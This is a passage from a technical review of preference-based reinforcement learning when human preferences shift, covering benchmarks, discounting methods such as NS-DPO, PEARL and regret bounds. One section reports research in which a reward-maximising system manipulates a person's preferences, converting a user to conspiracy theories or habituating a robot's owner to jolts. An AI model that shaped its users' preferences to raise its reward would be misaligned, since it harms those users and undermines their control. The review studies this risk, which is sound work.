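In the first two studies, the same labels and basic method gave average scores of 62 and 80. The gap must come from differences in implementation and random variation between runs, and it is larger than many of the improvements papers report for new methods. Scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking methods, even when the datasets have the same names.

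Success rates are noisy within a single study too. *PrefMoE* (2026) follows a common procedure for robot-arm tasks, with five training runs, each tested on ten episodes per evaluation. If a policy succeeds half the time, the average over the five runs has a standard error of about seven percentage points from chance in the test episodes alone. Averaging several evaluations reduces this error, but a lead of two or three points on such a test is weak evidence that one method is better.

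The tests by Yang and colleagues are harder for an agent that merely imitates, because the stored data contain little good behaviour. In one test, FB-PbRL received 2,000 comparisons drawn from 10,000 steps, while the other methods received the true reward for 10,000 steps. FB-PbRL averaged 826 on the four-legged tasks, compared with 562 for the method it builds on, but 699 on the two-legged tasks, compared with 720. FB-PbRL also fine-tuned its networks for each task, while the other methods only used the rewards to select a behaviour they had already learned, so the results don't show that comparisons carry more information than rewards.

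### Does any benchmark change the preference?

None of the benchmarks above changes the preference during or after training. In B-Pref, two teachers adjust their thresholds as the agent improves, but the reward behind their answers stays the same. The human datasets hold one set of answers for each task. Offline work typically follows the procedure in *PrefMoE*, which fits a reward model once, scores the stored moves and trains a policy, with no stage at which a teacher could change their mind. The cart-and-pole task from Shin and colleagues comes closest because it has three different preferences over the same data, but it tests whether OPRL can learn each behaviour, not whether an agent that has learned one can switch to another.

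Tests of this kind do exist for numerical rewards. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) reports that researchers usually replace the rewards or switch the goal partway through, and some reverse a preference or change the penalty for unsafe behaviour. It describes such shifts as the cleanest test of whether an agent adapts, because behaviour that was best before the switch becomes a misleading example after it. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) includes two tasks in which a two-legged robot's target speed rises or falls after an initial phase, all within one episode of 30,000 steps. However, the robot gets numerical rewards, so it finds out about the change without asking anyone.

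Comparisons do not appear to have a widely used equivalent. The gap extends to language models, where *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating the reward as static. A basic test would be easy to build with a simulated teacher, since the program only has to switch reward functions halfway through. Human data would be more expensive, because people would have to label clips again under the new preference.

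Without such a test, a benchmark score does not measure how far performance falls after a shift or how many new answers the agent needs to recover. Two robots that have learned the fast crossing get the same score, even if one would need ten answers to learn the gentle crossing and the other would need a thousand.

Good results with unreliable teachers do not fill this gap, and could even be misleading. If a tenth of the answers conflict with the rest, they may be scattered errors from B-Pref's Mistake teacher, which a robust learner should ignore. But they may also be the latest answers from an owner whose wishes have changed, in which case only they reflect what the owner wants now. A learner that uses only the number of answers that agree cannot distinguish these cases, and the better it ignores errors, the longer it will keep following the old preference.

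## Why does a model fitted to fixed preferences fail when preferences shift?

When a teacher's preference shifts, some of the stored answers can become wrong, and the data doesn't show which ones. The harm depends on what shifted.

### Four kinds of preference shift

| Kind of shift | Example in the room | What happens to the old answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | The owner minds jolts a little more each month | They become less accurate with age |
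| Reversal | The owner starts using the robot to carry glasses, and c rises from 0.5 to 2 | Those that favoured speed now point the wrong way |
| New person | A relative with different tastes takes over the robot | They describe somebody else |
| New criterion | A baby arrives, and noise begins to matter | They stay true but leave something out |

Preferences can drift simply because people get used to a robot. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who used a navigation robot in repeated sessions. They often revised their first opinions. Some grew more confident, while others stayed the same or lost confidence in the third week.

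Preferences may start to shift while the agent is still learning. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) suggests that people scoring an agent reward any attempt at first and later expect success. In two of its three games, the same person gave very different scores to similar behaviour. Careless scoring would produce the same inconsistency, so this is weak evidence that people's standards changed.

A preference shift makes different data out of date than a change in the environment does. When the owner starts to mind jolts, their earlier answers are out of date, but the robot's records of where its moves lead stay valid. A slippery floor makes those records out of date without changing what the owner wants. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures the two kinds of change separately, with one total for how much the rewards change from episode to episode and another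 for how much the transition probabilities change. Either change can require a new policy. Abdelfattah, Kasmarik and Hu (2023), in *A Robust Policy Bootstrapping Algorithm for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, point out that an agent with one policy for one preference has to optimise a different policy whenever the preference changes.

Sometimes the robot's behavior changes while the owner and the room stay the same. As the robot learns to score higher, it moves into situations that the compared clips never showed, where the reward model's predictions are unreliable. The result can look like a preference shift, because the owner suddenly dislikes what the robot does. Asking the owner about the new situations would help in both cases, but only a preference shift makes the old answers wrong.

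### Old answers outvote new ones

Suppose a teacher compares options A and B 900 times and prefers A in 810 of them. The teacher's preference then reverses, and A wins only 10 of the next 100 comparisons. A has now won 820 of the 1,000 comparisons, or 82%. Training with the cross-entropy loss fits this pooled share, so the model still ranks A well above B. The last column shows the difference in return that the Bradley-Terry model infers.

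| New answers | Pooled share for A | Estimated return of A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 82% | 1.5 |
| 300 | 70% | 0.8 |
| 900 | 50% | 0 |
| 2,700 | 30% | −0.8 |

The correct difference after the reversal is −2.2. The learner needs 900 new answers to reach a tie, and even 2,700 leave its estimate far too close to zero. Yet the new answers are informative on their own, since a majority of just the first nine would favour B with a probability of 99.9%. The number of new answers needed grows with the number of old ones, so a teacher who had given 9,000 old answers would have to give 9,000 new ones for a tie.

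The calculation assumes that the old and new answers concern the same options. If the new answers concern a kind of clip that the old ones didn't cover, a flexible model can fit both sets. The old answers therefore outweigh the new ones most when preferences reverse and least when a new criterion appears.

A learner that stops asking does worse still. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves this for a choice between two actions, where the better action switches once at an unknown time. If the learner never uses the feedback that follows its actions, its expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. When every switching time is equally likely, its best plan is to change actions halfway through, which still leads to about T/4 mistakes on average. A learner that corrects itself after its first mistake makes mistakes only in proportion to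 the number of switches. But this assumes that one mistake reveals the new preference, which isn't true of noisy comparisons.

### A criterion that never varied has no weight

Suppose the owner's score for a crossing is

−(number of moves) − c × (number of jolts) − n × (amount of noise).

If the two clips in every pair are equally noisy, the noise term cancels, and the loss is the same whether n is 0 or 100. If instead every jolt makes a fixed amount of noise, the answers determine only the combined penalty for a jolt and its noise. If the owner later stops minding jolts but still hates noise, the robot should drop the jolt part of that penalty, but it cannot determine how large that part is.

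Agents that receive numerical rewards can make a similar mistake. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right. Agents trained on it can learn to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, and the two behaviors look the same during training.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied how often reward models make such mistakes. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they mixed random actions into an expert policy, from none to 100%, to get trajectories of very different quality. A program compared all pairs of 324 trajectories by their true return, which gave 52,326 error-free answers. The reward models predicted the answers for new pairs almost perfectly, but agents trained with these models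 did badly.

| Task | Correct predictions on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The agent failed because it found behaviour that the reward model overrated, not because it was poorly trained. In the feeding task, the failing policy scored 277 under the learned reward and the successful one scored 124, but their true returns were −27 and 129.

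In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the trajectories, so its distance to the mouth and its position along that line decreased together. The reward model learned to use the signed position instead of the distance, so the score kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the stored data, and the agent folded its arm and spun.

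More answers of the same kind helped only in some tasks. Success in feeding rose from 6% with 780 answers to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with all 52,326, but success in scratching never got above about 1%. Removing irrelevant inputs helped a lot with reaching, but it didn't help with feeding because the input the model used incorrectly was a relevant one.

Another test is more directly relevant to new criteria. When Tien's group hid the information about the food from the reward model, the robot's success rate at feeding fell from 97% to 4%. It brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. So a reward model may need information that the policy does not. If an owner begins to care about noise and the reward model has no input for noise, no number of answers will teach it the new criterion.

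The results are averages of only three runs, and the problem doesn't always occur. For a running robot whose true reward depends mainly on speed, the learned reward broadly agreed with the true one with 7,140 or more answers. The program's preferences also stayed the same throughout, so the experiments test how fragile learned rewards are, not how they respond to a preference shift. They do show that a model can predict familiar pairs accurately without having weighed the criteria correctly. A shift that changes one weight can expose errors that were harmless before.

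### The robot stops showing what its owner now wants

Suppose the robot has learned the best policy for an owner whose c is 0.5. It moves fast on squares 0, 1 and 2 99% of the time and always moves gently on square 3. About 98% of its crossings are then "fast, fast", so a random pair of crossings has a 96% chance of being identical.

When c rises to 2, four gentle moves become the best crossing. An untrained robot that chooses moves at random produces this crossing once in 16 attempts, but the trained robot does so about once in a million. Only about four in 100 random queries give the owner any difference to judge. Most of these compare a crossing with one jolt to a crossing with two, so the owner's answers could still lead the robot away from its old habit in small steps. If the robot no longer explores at all, no query can reveal the new preference.

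Some methods that need fewer answers when the preference is fixed could make this worse. QPA asks only about the latest trajectories, so it would not ask about the gentle crossings from early training that are still in the replay buffer. PB² keeps several agents that behave differently, but its explorers have to score well under the current reward model, which still reflects the old preference. The experiments with these methods didn't include a preference shift, so the size of the effect is unknown.

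A text experiment in which preferences actually shifted supports the same conclusion. *PREFER* (2026) summarises product reviews for a simulated user whose interest moves gradually from one aspect of the product to another. The user reacts only to the evidence that the system selects. Both versions of the system lagged behind the change, but the one that selected evidence partly at random recovered better.

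Narrow behaviour also leaves gaps in the reward model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained an agent from comparisons in the usual way, then froze the reward model and used it to train new agents from scratch. In the main task, cheetah running, a program that followed the Bradley-Terry model gave 2,000 answers per run. The researchers kept this number fixed and varied how much the first agent practised between rounds of questions. For each amount of practice, they did ten runs and trained five new agents on each resulting reward model.

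When the first agent practised for longer, it ran better, but the new agents ran worse. In the two datasets the researchers examined, the clips were concentrated among high rewards after 8 million steps of practice, but covered low and high rewards more evenly after 1 million. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a reward model trained mostly on good behaviour gives poor guidance to a beginner, whose behaviour is still bad. The first agent avoided this problem because it learned from earlier versions of the model when it was a beginner.

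Longer practice did no such harm in a small grid where the agent could easily find the best policy. In another grid, the agent earned its reward by staying in one of two rooms, so the clips rarely showed the other room. Single reward models sometimes gave high scores to places in that other room by mistake, and many of the new agents earned almost no return. Averaging five reward models reduced these errors, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original one.

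The preference never changed, as in Tien's experiments. But an agent that has to abandon its old behaviour is like a beginner, because on the way to the new behaviour it passes through situations the teacher has rarely judged.

### One score for people who disagree

Suppose two people share the robot, one with c at 0.5 and the other with c at 2, and each answers half of the queries comparing the fast crossing with the one that takes four gentle moves. The first person prefers the fast crossing 73% of the time and the second 12%, so the pooled share is 43%. A single reward model fits this share with c at 1.15, which matches neither person. Under that model the gentle crossing scores slightly higher, so the person who likes speed gets a return of −4 instead of −3.

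The model can also change when nobody's preferences do. If the person who likes speed starts answering three out of four queries, the pooled share of answers favoring speed rises to 58%, and the robot goes back to rushing.

Averages of this kind can hide strong disagreement. In a user study with 32 participants, *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026) found that 14 preferred one robot system, 15 preferred the other and three had no preference. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices would give the systems almost equal scores, which is accurate only for the three participants with no preference. If one of the other 29 uses the robot at home, the pooled model is of little help in predicting what that person prefers. The difference between that person and the group has the same effect as a preference shift.

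The lower bound in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* implies that no algorithm could avoid all of the loss. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* argues that training a separate reward model for each group of people cannot account for later changes in their preferences, because somebody has to choose the set of models in advance.

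### Experiments that change the preference itself

Direct tests in robotics appear to be scarce. The closest is *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025), which added a new criterion to a task that a robot had already learned. For example, a robot arm that could close a drawer now had to do so from the right. A simulated teacher with an error rate of about 10% gave 20 to 400 new answers, depending on the task. The paper compares several ways of updating the reward model, including continuing training on the new answers alone and using the old and new answers together. Its own method, also called FLoRA, leaves the old model unchanged and trains a small correction on top of it.

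Each cell in the table gives the return on the original task, followed by the return under the new criterion. Higher is better for both.

| Task | New answers | New answers only | Old and new answers | FLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 200 | 2,971 / −18 | 2,432 / −29 | 3,576 / −94 |
| Closing a drawer | 400 | 3,412 / −11 | 3,663 / −3 | 4,622 / −4 |
| Pressing a button | 200 | 210 / −22 | 1,035 / −5 | 1,044 / −13 |
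| Pressing a button | 400 | 1,290 / −7 | 1,638 / −12 | 1,825 / −4 |
| Two-legged walking | 50 | 328 / 722 | 561 / 826 | 482 / 633 |
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 333 / 864 | 622 / 916 | 686 / 917 |

Training on the new answers alone damaged the original skill. Across six tasks with two label budgets each, it had the lowest return of any method on the original task in 11 of the 12 cases. Marta and colleagues call this loss catastrophic reward forgetting. It happens because the new clips cover only a small part of what the robot can do, and the model overfits to them. For example, a robot that has learned to avoid the left side of the drawer may push against the table instead of closing the drawer.

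In eight of the 12 cases, the model trained on both old and new answers did better under the new criterion than the model trained on new answers alone. This is probably because the teacher still wanted the drawer closed, so most of the old answers remained correct. A reversed preference would be a harder test for this approach. FLoRA's results were mixed when there were few answers. With 200 answers about the drawer, it preserved the original skill best but did worse under the new criterion than the other two methods in the table.

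In another test, a real four-legged robot had to follow a person while keeping to one side. It succeeded in 10% of 20 attempts with new answers alone, compared with 65% with FLoRA. With SURF, which generates extra labels itself, the robot succeeded in 75% of attempts but nearly collided in 40%, compared with 10% with FLoRA.

*Residual Reward Models* tests something like a preference reversal. Its method adds a learned correction to a rough starting reward, and in one test the researchers reversed that starting reward. An agent trained on the reversed reward alone learned nothing useful. With fresh answers from a simulated teacher, the correction overcame the reversal, and the agent reached 100% success. No old answers contradicted the new ones, so the test shows that a learner can recover from a wrong starting reward, but not whether it can recover from outdated labels. The paper also reports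 that simply fine-tuning a reward model learned from demonstrations left the agent stuck at 20% success in a button task.

The remaining tests come from other fields. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), a student's preferred teaching style switches partway through a tutoring dialogue. A system that kept inferring the preference from the student's replies matched that preference better than systems with a fixed style, for switches in both directions. In *PEARL* (2026), 75% of the simulated users reverse their preferences over three rounds of training, and every method's performance falls sharply during those rounds.

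### When is it enough to retrain on fresh answers?

An owner whose preferences have changed could discard the old answers and start again. In the example with options A and B, this solves the problem at once, because the 100 new answers clearly favour B. The robot can still use its stored moves, because the new reward model can rescore them, as in PEBBLE.

Whether this is practical depends first on the teacher's time. The table assumes three to five seconds per answer, the pace of Christiano's contractors.

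| Example | Answers | Teacher's time |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip with STAR | 50 | 3–4 minutes |
| Opening a window, with five volunteers (*Residual Reward Models*) | 400 | 20–33 minutes |
| Walking and running with PEBBLE | 1,400 | 1.2–1.9 hours |
| Usual schedule for robot-arm tasks (*Residual Reward Models*) | 5,000 | 4–7 hours |

Relearning from scratch after each shift is reasonable for the tasks at the top of the table but unrealistic for those at the bottom. Suppose an owner spends ten minutes a week on queries, enough for about 150 answers. A task that needs 400 answers then takes almost three weeks to relearn. If preferences shift twice a year, the robot is out of date about 10% of the time, which many owners would accept. If they shift every four weeks, it is out of date two-thirds of the time. A task that needs 5,000 answers takes 33 weeks to relearn, so with two shifts a year, preferences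 always shift again before the robot has finished.

The figure of 400 may be optimistic. In the window task, PEBBLE struggled even with that many answers, and a method that began with a useful rough reward did better. The robot also needs time to practise. The schedule with 5,000 answers involves 500,000 steps, which would take a real robot about 14 hours at ten steps a second. Simulation or a good store of past behaviour can avoid most of this practice.

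New answers also don't fix every fault. If noise is the same in all the new clips, its weight remains undetermined. If the robot still shows only fast crossings, the owner still has nothing better to choose. Answers from several people still produce an average of their preferences. Discarding everything also means that whatever the owner still wants, such as reaching the dock, must be learned again from the new answers.

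Retraining therefore works best when the change is rare and sudden, the owner notices and reports it, and the task needs a few hundred answers at most. When preferences drift gradually, there is no obvious time to retrain. If the owner retrains too early, the new model is fitted to a preference that is still changing, but the old behaviour continues while they wait for the preference to settle.

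## How can a learner keep up with preferences that change over time?

Instead of discarding all its old answers at once, a learner can gradually give them less weight as new ones arrive.

### Discounting and sliding windows

Discounting multiplies the weight of every stored answer by a factor γ, slightly below 1, whenever a new answer arrives. This γ is separate from the one that discounts future rewards. If γ is 0.99, the latest answer has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.99, and the one 100 answers before the latest 0.37.

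After n new answers, the older ones make up at most γⁿ of the total weight. γⁿ drops below half when n reaches 69, so 69 new answers outweigh any number of opposing older ones, if the new answers are as consistent as the old. With equal weights, the learner in the earlier example needed 900 new answers to reach a tie.

Because older comparisons count for less, the total weight never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here, so the estimate stays noisy even if the preference never changes. The last column of the table shows the standard error when a teacher chooses each of two options half the time.

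| γ | New answers that outweigh any history | Total weight of all answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 11 points |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 3.5 points |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 1.1 points |

With equal weights, the standard error would be 0.5 points after 10,000 answers and would keep shrinking.

A sliding window gives the latest answers equal weight and ignores the rest. A window of 199 answers has the same standard error as discounting with γ = 0.99, and the answers have the same average age, 99 answers. After preferences shift, it takes 100 new answers to outweigh the old ones with the window, compared with 69 with discounting. But after 199 new answers, the window contains no old ones, whereas discounting still gives them 14% of the weight.

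Both methods lag behind a steady drift. If an owner gives 150 answers a week and the answers used are on average 99 answers old, the estimate reflects what the owner wanted four or five days ago. Both methods also weight an answer only by its age. The owner still wants the robot to reach its dock, but if no recent query has tested this, the older answers that show it still lose weight.

### A time-weighted loss

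Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to language models. For a reward model, their loss is

loss = −Σ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) log P(σᵢ⁺ ≻ σᵢ⁻),

where tᵢ is the time step of answer i, T is the present, and P is the Bradley-Terry probability under the present reward. With γ at 1, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The weight depends on the date of an answer, so 150 answers from one afternoon all count equally.

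The method itself, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), has no separate reward model. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training a language model on comparisons, which scores a response a to a prompt x by

h(x, a) = τ log [π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)].

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model, and τ is a constant. The full loss for preferred responses a⁺ and rejected responses a⁻ is

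loss = −Σ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) log [1 / (1 + exp(h(xᵢ, aᵢ⁻) − h(xᵢ, aᵢ⁺)))].

Son and colleagues prove a guarantee for policies that score responses by a weighted sum of d known features. Let B be a limit on the total distance that the true weights move over T time steps. If γ is 1 − √(B/(dT)), the trained policy's expected reward falls short of the best policy's by at most about

d √B / n^(1/4)

after n comparisons, apart from logarithms. Methods for fixed preferences achieve a rate of 1/√n, so halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many comparisons here instead of four times as many. The learner must also know B in advance. If the data arrive at a steady rate, the bound shrinks only when B grows more slowly than √n, which rules out a preference that drifts at the same pace forever.

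In a synthetic test, preferences over 16 options stayed fixed for 33 time steps, changed gradually over the next 33, then stayed fixed again. The theoretical formula gives a γ of about 0.94 for this drift, but final accuracy was similar for any γ between 0.5 and 0.9. A sliding-window version did about as well as NS-DPO after more training, and ordinary DPO did worst.

The larger tests used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one test, one automatic reward model labelled the comparisons before a change point and another labelled those after it. When the change came at step 81 of 100, only a fifth of the 10,000 labels reflected the new preference. With γ at 0.95, NS-DPO gave that fifth about 65% of the total weight. DPO mostly learned the old preference, and across the tests with sudden changes, NS-DPO was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate. Its accuracy stayed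 above 50% even when the two reward models disagreed about every pair, though guessing would get 50%.

NS-DPO also matched DPO when preferences did not change. The short memory probably did little harm because each time step had about 100 labels, so the weights added up to about 2,000 labels. An owner who answers a few queries a week would give the learner far fewer. In another set of tests, where preferences switched from helpfulness to safety, the researchers calculated γ from the true date of the change, which a learner in real use would not know.

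When survey opinions moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil, NS-DPO predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with around 55% for DPO. Adding the date to each prompt hardly helped DPO.

### Forgetting only what turned out wrong

*PEARL* proposes selective forgetting instead. The method chooses one of several options for a user, such as one of four chatbot responses, and learns from the user's rating. It picks the option with the highest value of

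μ + b ε σ,

where μ is the predicted rating, σ is the uncertainty due to lack of evidence, ε is a running average of recent prediction errors for this user, and b is a constant. While predictions are accurate, ε is small and the method picks the option with the highest predicted rating. When they go wrong, it tries options it has less evidence about.

A surprising rating also makes the method somewhat less certain again, but only about the features of the option that was rated. Suppose a user who liked long, formal responses now wants short, formal ones. The errors come from length, so the method starts exploring length again and keeps what it has learned about formality. If a shift affects 5 of 128 feature directions, uniform forgetting adds about 25 times as much uncertainty in total to have the same effect on those five.

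In a simulation with ten users and ten options, the researchers had a network learn the users' preferences from 500 interactions, then reversed every preference. The table shows average rewards in the third round of 50 interactions.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.848 |
| Exploration without selective forgetting | 0.795 |
| Random choice | 0.776 |
| Sliding window of 50 interactions | 0.754 |
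| No exploration | 0.711 |

The method without exploration did worse than random choice because it kept picking the options that had previously done well. The low ratings these options now received gave it no information about the alternatives. The robot that shows its owner only fast crossings has the same problem.

The main test used ratings that about 1,500 people gave to responses from 21 language models. The researchers reversed some users' ratings and measured the average reward after ten passes through the data.

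| Users with reversed ratings | PEARL | No exploration | No updates | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

When preferences were stable, exploration caused a small loss that was not statistically significant. Continuing to learn mattered most. When 75% of users had their preferences reversed, a model that never updated did worse than random choice.

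The evidence for selective forgetting is weaker than the table suggests. Real use doesn't allow ten passes over the same interactions. In the first pass, PEARL led by only 0.004 when half the users' preferences were reversed, which is not significant, and the method without exploration was ahead when a quarter were reversed. When the reversal happened gradually over three rounds, PEARL finished at 0.641, compared with 0.639 without selective forgetting.

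When half the users' preferences were reversed, the best sliding window scored 0.560 and the best discounting method scored 0.614. But the largest window held only 1,000 interactions, fewer than one per user, so this was a poor test of sliding windows.

These experiments tested NS-DPO and PEARL on text and simulated choices, not on robot trajectories. The time-weighted loss would work unchanged for a reward model for clips, since it only alters how much each pair counts. PEARL would need more adaptation because, once in use, it relies on numerical ratings. It uses the size of an error to control both exploration and forgetting, and a comparison shows only which option won. The robot experiments with FLoRA added a new criterion only once, so they don't test continuous drift.

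### What regret bounds promise

For dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two options to compare, theory shows how much change a learner can handle. The usual measure is dynamic regret, which compares each choice with the option that is best at that moment. If the current best option would beat one of the two chosen options 60% of the time and the other 70%, the regret for that round is the average margin above 50%, or (0.1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.15.

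In *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gupta (2021) prove that with K options, T rounds and S periods of stable preferences, dynamic regret can stay below about √(SKT). Learning afresh in a period of T/S rounds adds about √(KT/S) regret, so S such periods add up to about √(SKT). The table gives the bound for 10 options and 10,000 rounds, without constants and logarithms.

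| Stable periods | Total regret | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 632 | 0.06 |
| 25 | 1,581 | 0.16 |
| 250 | 5,000 | 0.50 |

The last row promises nothing, because no round can cost more than 0.5. The bound therefore becomes empty when preferences change every 40 rounds.

For gradual drift, the bound is about V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3), where V is the sum of the largest changes in any win probability from each round to the next. The cube root comes from the trade-off between noise and lag in discounting. A memory of m answers produces noise of about 1/√m and a lag of about mV/T. These are equal when m is (T/V)^(2/3), which gives an error per round of about (V/T)^(1/3). If a win probability slides from 90% to 10%, V is 0.8 and the bound for the same example is about 930.

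Saha and Gupta's algorithm keeps a weight for each option and, after every round, gives each one a small share of the total weight. This lets an option that has lost for a long time recover quickly if preferences change. Their lower bounds show that, in general, no algorithm can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. However, if the learner doesn't know S in advance, the guarantee weakens to S√(KT), which doubles the figure for four periods to 1,265.

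Many preference changes do no harm, since two poor options can swap places without affecting the best choice. *ANACONDA* (2022) therefore also considers measures that count only changes of the best option, or only severe changes. *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) proves a bound of about √(KLT), where L is roughly the number of severe shifts, for an algorithm that doesn't know L. The bound requires strong stochastic transitivity and the stochastic triangle inequality, two ordering conditions also used in the tabular proofs.

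### A change of mind or a careless answer?

Without those conditions, a learner may be unable to tell changing preferences from pure noise. Suk and Agarwal construct an example with three options. Before each round, a hidden coin toss decides the teacher's preferences. On heads, option 1 always beats option 3 and narrowly beats option 2, which narrowly beats option 3. On tails, all of these preferences are reversed.

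Option 2 is always safe, because it never loses by more than a tiny margin. But averaged over the coin tosses, every option beats every other exactly half the time, so the answers look as if the teacher picked at random. The learner cannot work out which option is safe, because relabelling the options would produce the same answers. For any algorithm, at least one environment of this kind causes a regret of at least T/8, a quarter of the worst possible total.

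Real preferences rarely change every round, so the order of the answers usually contains some information. Suppose a teacher has preferred A to B 90% of the time, and the learner starts with odds of 1 in 1,000 that this has reversed to 10%. Each new answer for B multiplies the odds of a reversal by 9, and each answer for A divides them by 9. A reversal becomes more likely than not once B leads by four answers. If the teacher had preferred A only 60% of the time and the reversal were to 40%, each answer would change the odds by a factor of 1.5. B would then need a lead of 18, which would take about 90 answers on average after a reversal.

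A learner can tell carelessness from reversal by comparing a teacher's new answers with their old ones. A teacher who stops paying attention agrees with their old answers about half the time, while one whose preference has reversed agrees much less often. A teacher who no longer cares either way is harder to distinguish from a careless one, because both produce agreement near 50%. To separate them, the learner could include a few queries with an obvious answer, such as a robot that reaches the dock against one that stops halfway. A careless teacher would get some of these wrong, but a teacher who has only become indifferent to jolts would not. These checks use up some of the teacher's answers, and they work only if the obvious preference hasn't changed.

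Neither of the two methods above makes this distinction. NS-DPO gives the most weight to the newest answers, including careless ones. PEARL's running average gives the latest error a weight of 0.7, so a single error of 0.6 raises ε from 0.05 to 0.44. The researchers describe this as detecting a shift within one interaction, but one careless rating has the same effect. The effect is usually brief, because two accurate predictions with errors of 0.05 bring ε back below 0.09.

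An apparent shift in preferences may also be a recurring pattern. Saha and Gupta note that the videos a person wants depend on the time of day and the season. Likewise, an owner may want gentle crossings only when the robot carries glasses. A reward model that takes the load as an input would serve this owner better than one that forgets and relearns the same preference every evening. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* points out that outdated evidence can become useful again when earlier conditions return, which is a reason to keep old answers with their dates.

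### Should a learner follow every change?

Even a learner that detects every real shift in preferences is open to the objection that it may have caused the shift. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process so that the agent's actions can change the person's reward function as well as the state of the environment. In its main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who objects at first, so the first exposure has a reward of −100. That exposure also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further one at +100. Over three or more rounds, a system that maximises total reward, scoring each exposure by Bob's preferences at the time, does best by converting him.

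The same calculation applies to the robot. Suppose its owner starts with c at 2 but would get used to jolts after ten fast crossings, so that c falls to 0.5. Rushing loses 2 per crossing for the first ten crossings, or 20 in total, and then gains 1 per crossing. A robot that plans more than 30 crossings ahead would therefore rush until its owner got used to the jolts. A robot that doesn't plan for this could still cause the same change by accident, and a learner that follows the latest answers would then accept the lower c as the owner's new preference.

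A system that keeps using a person's original preferences can lock them into views they would otherwise outgrow. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one. Retraining the system periodically may not help, since he would ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals, seven of which appear here.

| Whose judgement counts | Argument for it | Objection |
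|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are living through that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Hindsight is better informed | Ignores all their earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Seems to remove any reason to influence them | Locks in early views and can still cause harmful changes |
| The person as they would have developed without the system | Allows natural change | Gives up on helping people improve on that development, and can still influence them |
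| The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Rules out manipulation | Often permits only inaction |
| The person at the next step only | Prevents long-term manipulation | Still allows clickbait |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Gives a definite goal | Somebody has to choose it |

Son and colleagues place NS-DPO between the third and the last of these. The method treats people's current preferences as the right ones, but they then use a fixed model that reflects their past preferences.

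The eighth goal allows influence only if the outcome is at least as good as inaction under every preference the person could come to hold. Suppose leaving the robot uncharged is worth −5 to its owner. The gentle crossing passes because it is worth −4 for either value of c, but the fast one fails because it is worth −6 when c is 2. If staying uncharged is worth −10, both crossings pass, and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. For Bob, only inaction passes.

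Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that systems should avoid all influence, since changing people can be the whole purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. They also observe that people help one another acceptably without a settled theory of which of a person's wishes count when that person changes. A person can sometimes say in advance which changes to ignore. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her later request, though clear, doesn't settle whether the assistant should follow it.

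## How can a learner adapt to a new preference from a few comparisons?

When a preference has shifted and the learner has good reason to follow the shift, the old comparisons are of little use and there are few new ones. Learning the new preference from those few is called few-shot adaptation. Information theory limits how much the learner can learn from them.

### What ten answers can convey

Suppose the robot has a list of 1,000 preferences that its owner might now hold, all equally likely. The best query splits the list in half, so that either answer rules out 500 candidates. Nine such answers still leave about two candidates, so the robot needs at least ten to identify the right one, even if the owner never makes a mistake.

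A wrong answer could rule out the right candidate, so an unreliable teacher's answers carry less information. If a share e of the answers is wrong, each one conveys at most

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits, where one bit is the content of a perfectly reliable yes or no. Picking out one of 1,000 candidates takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

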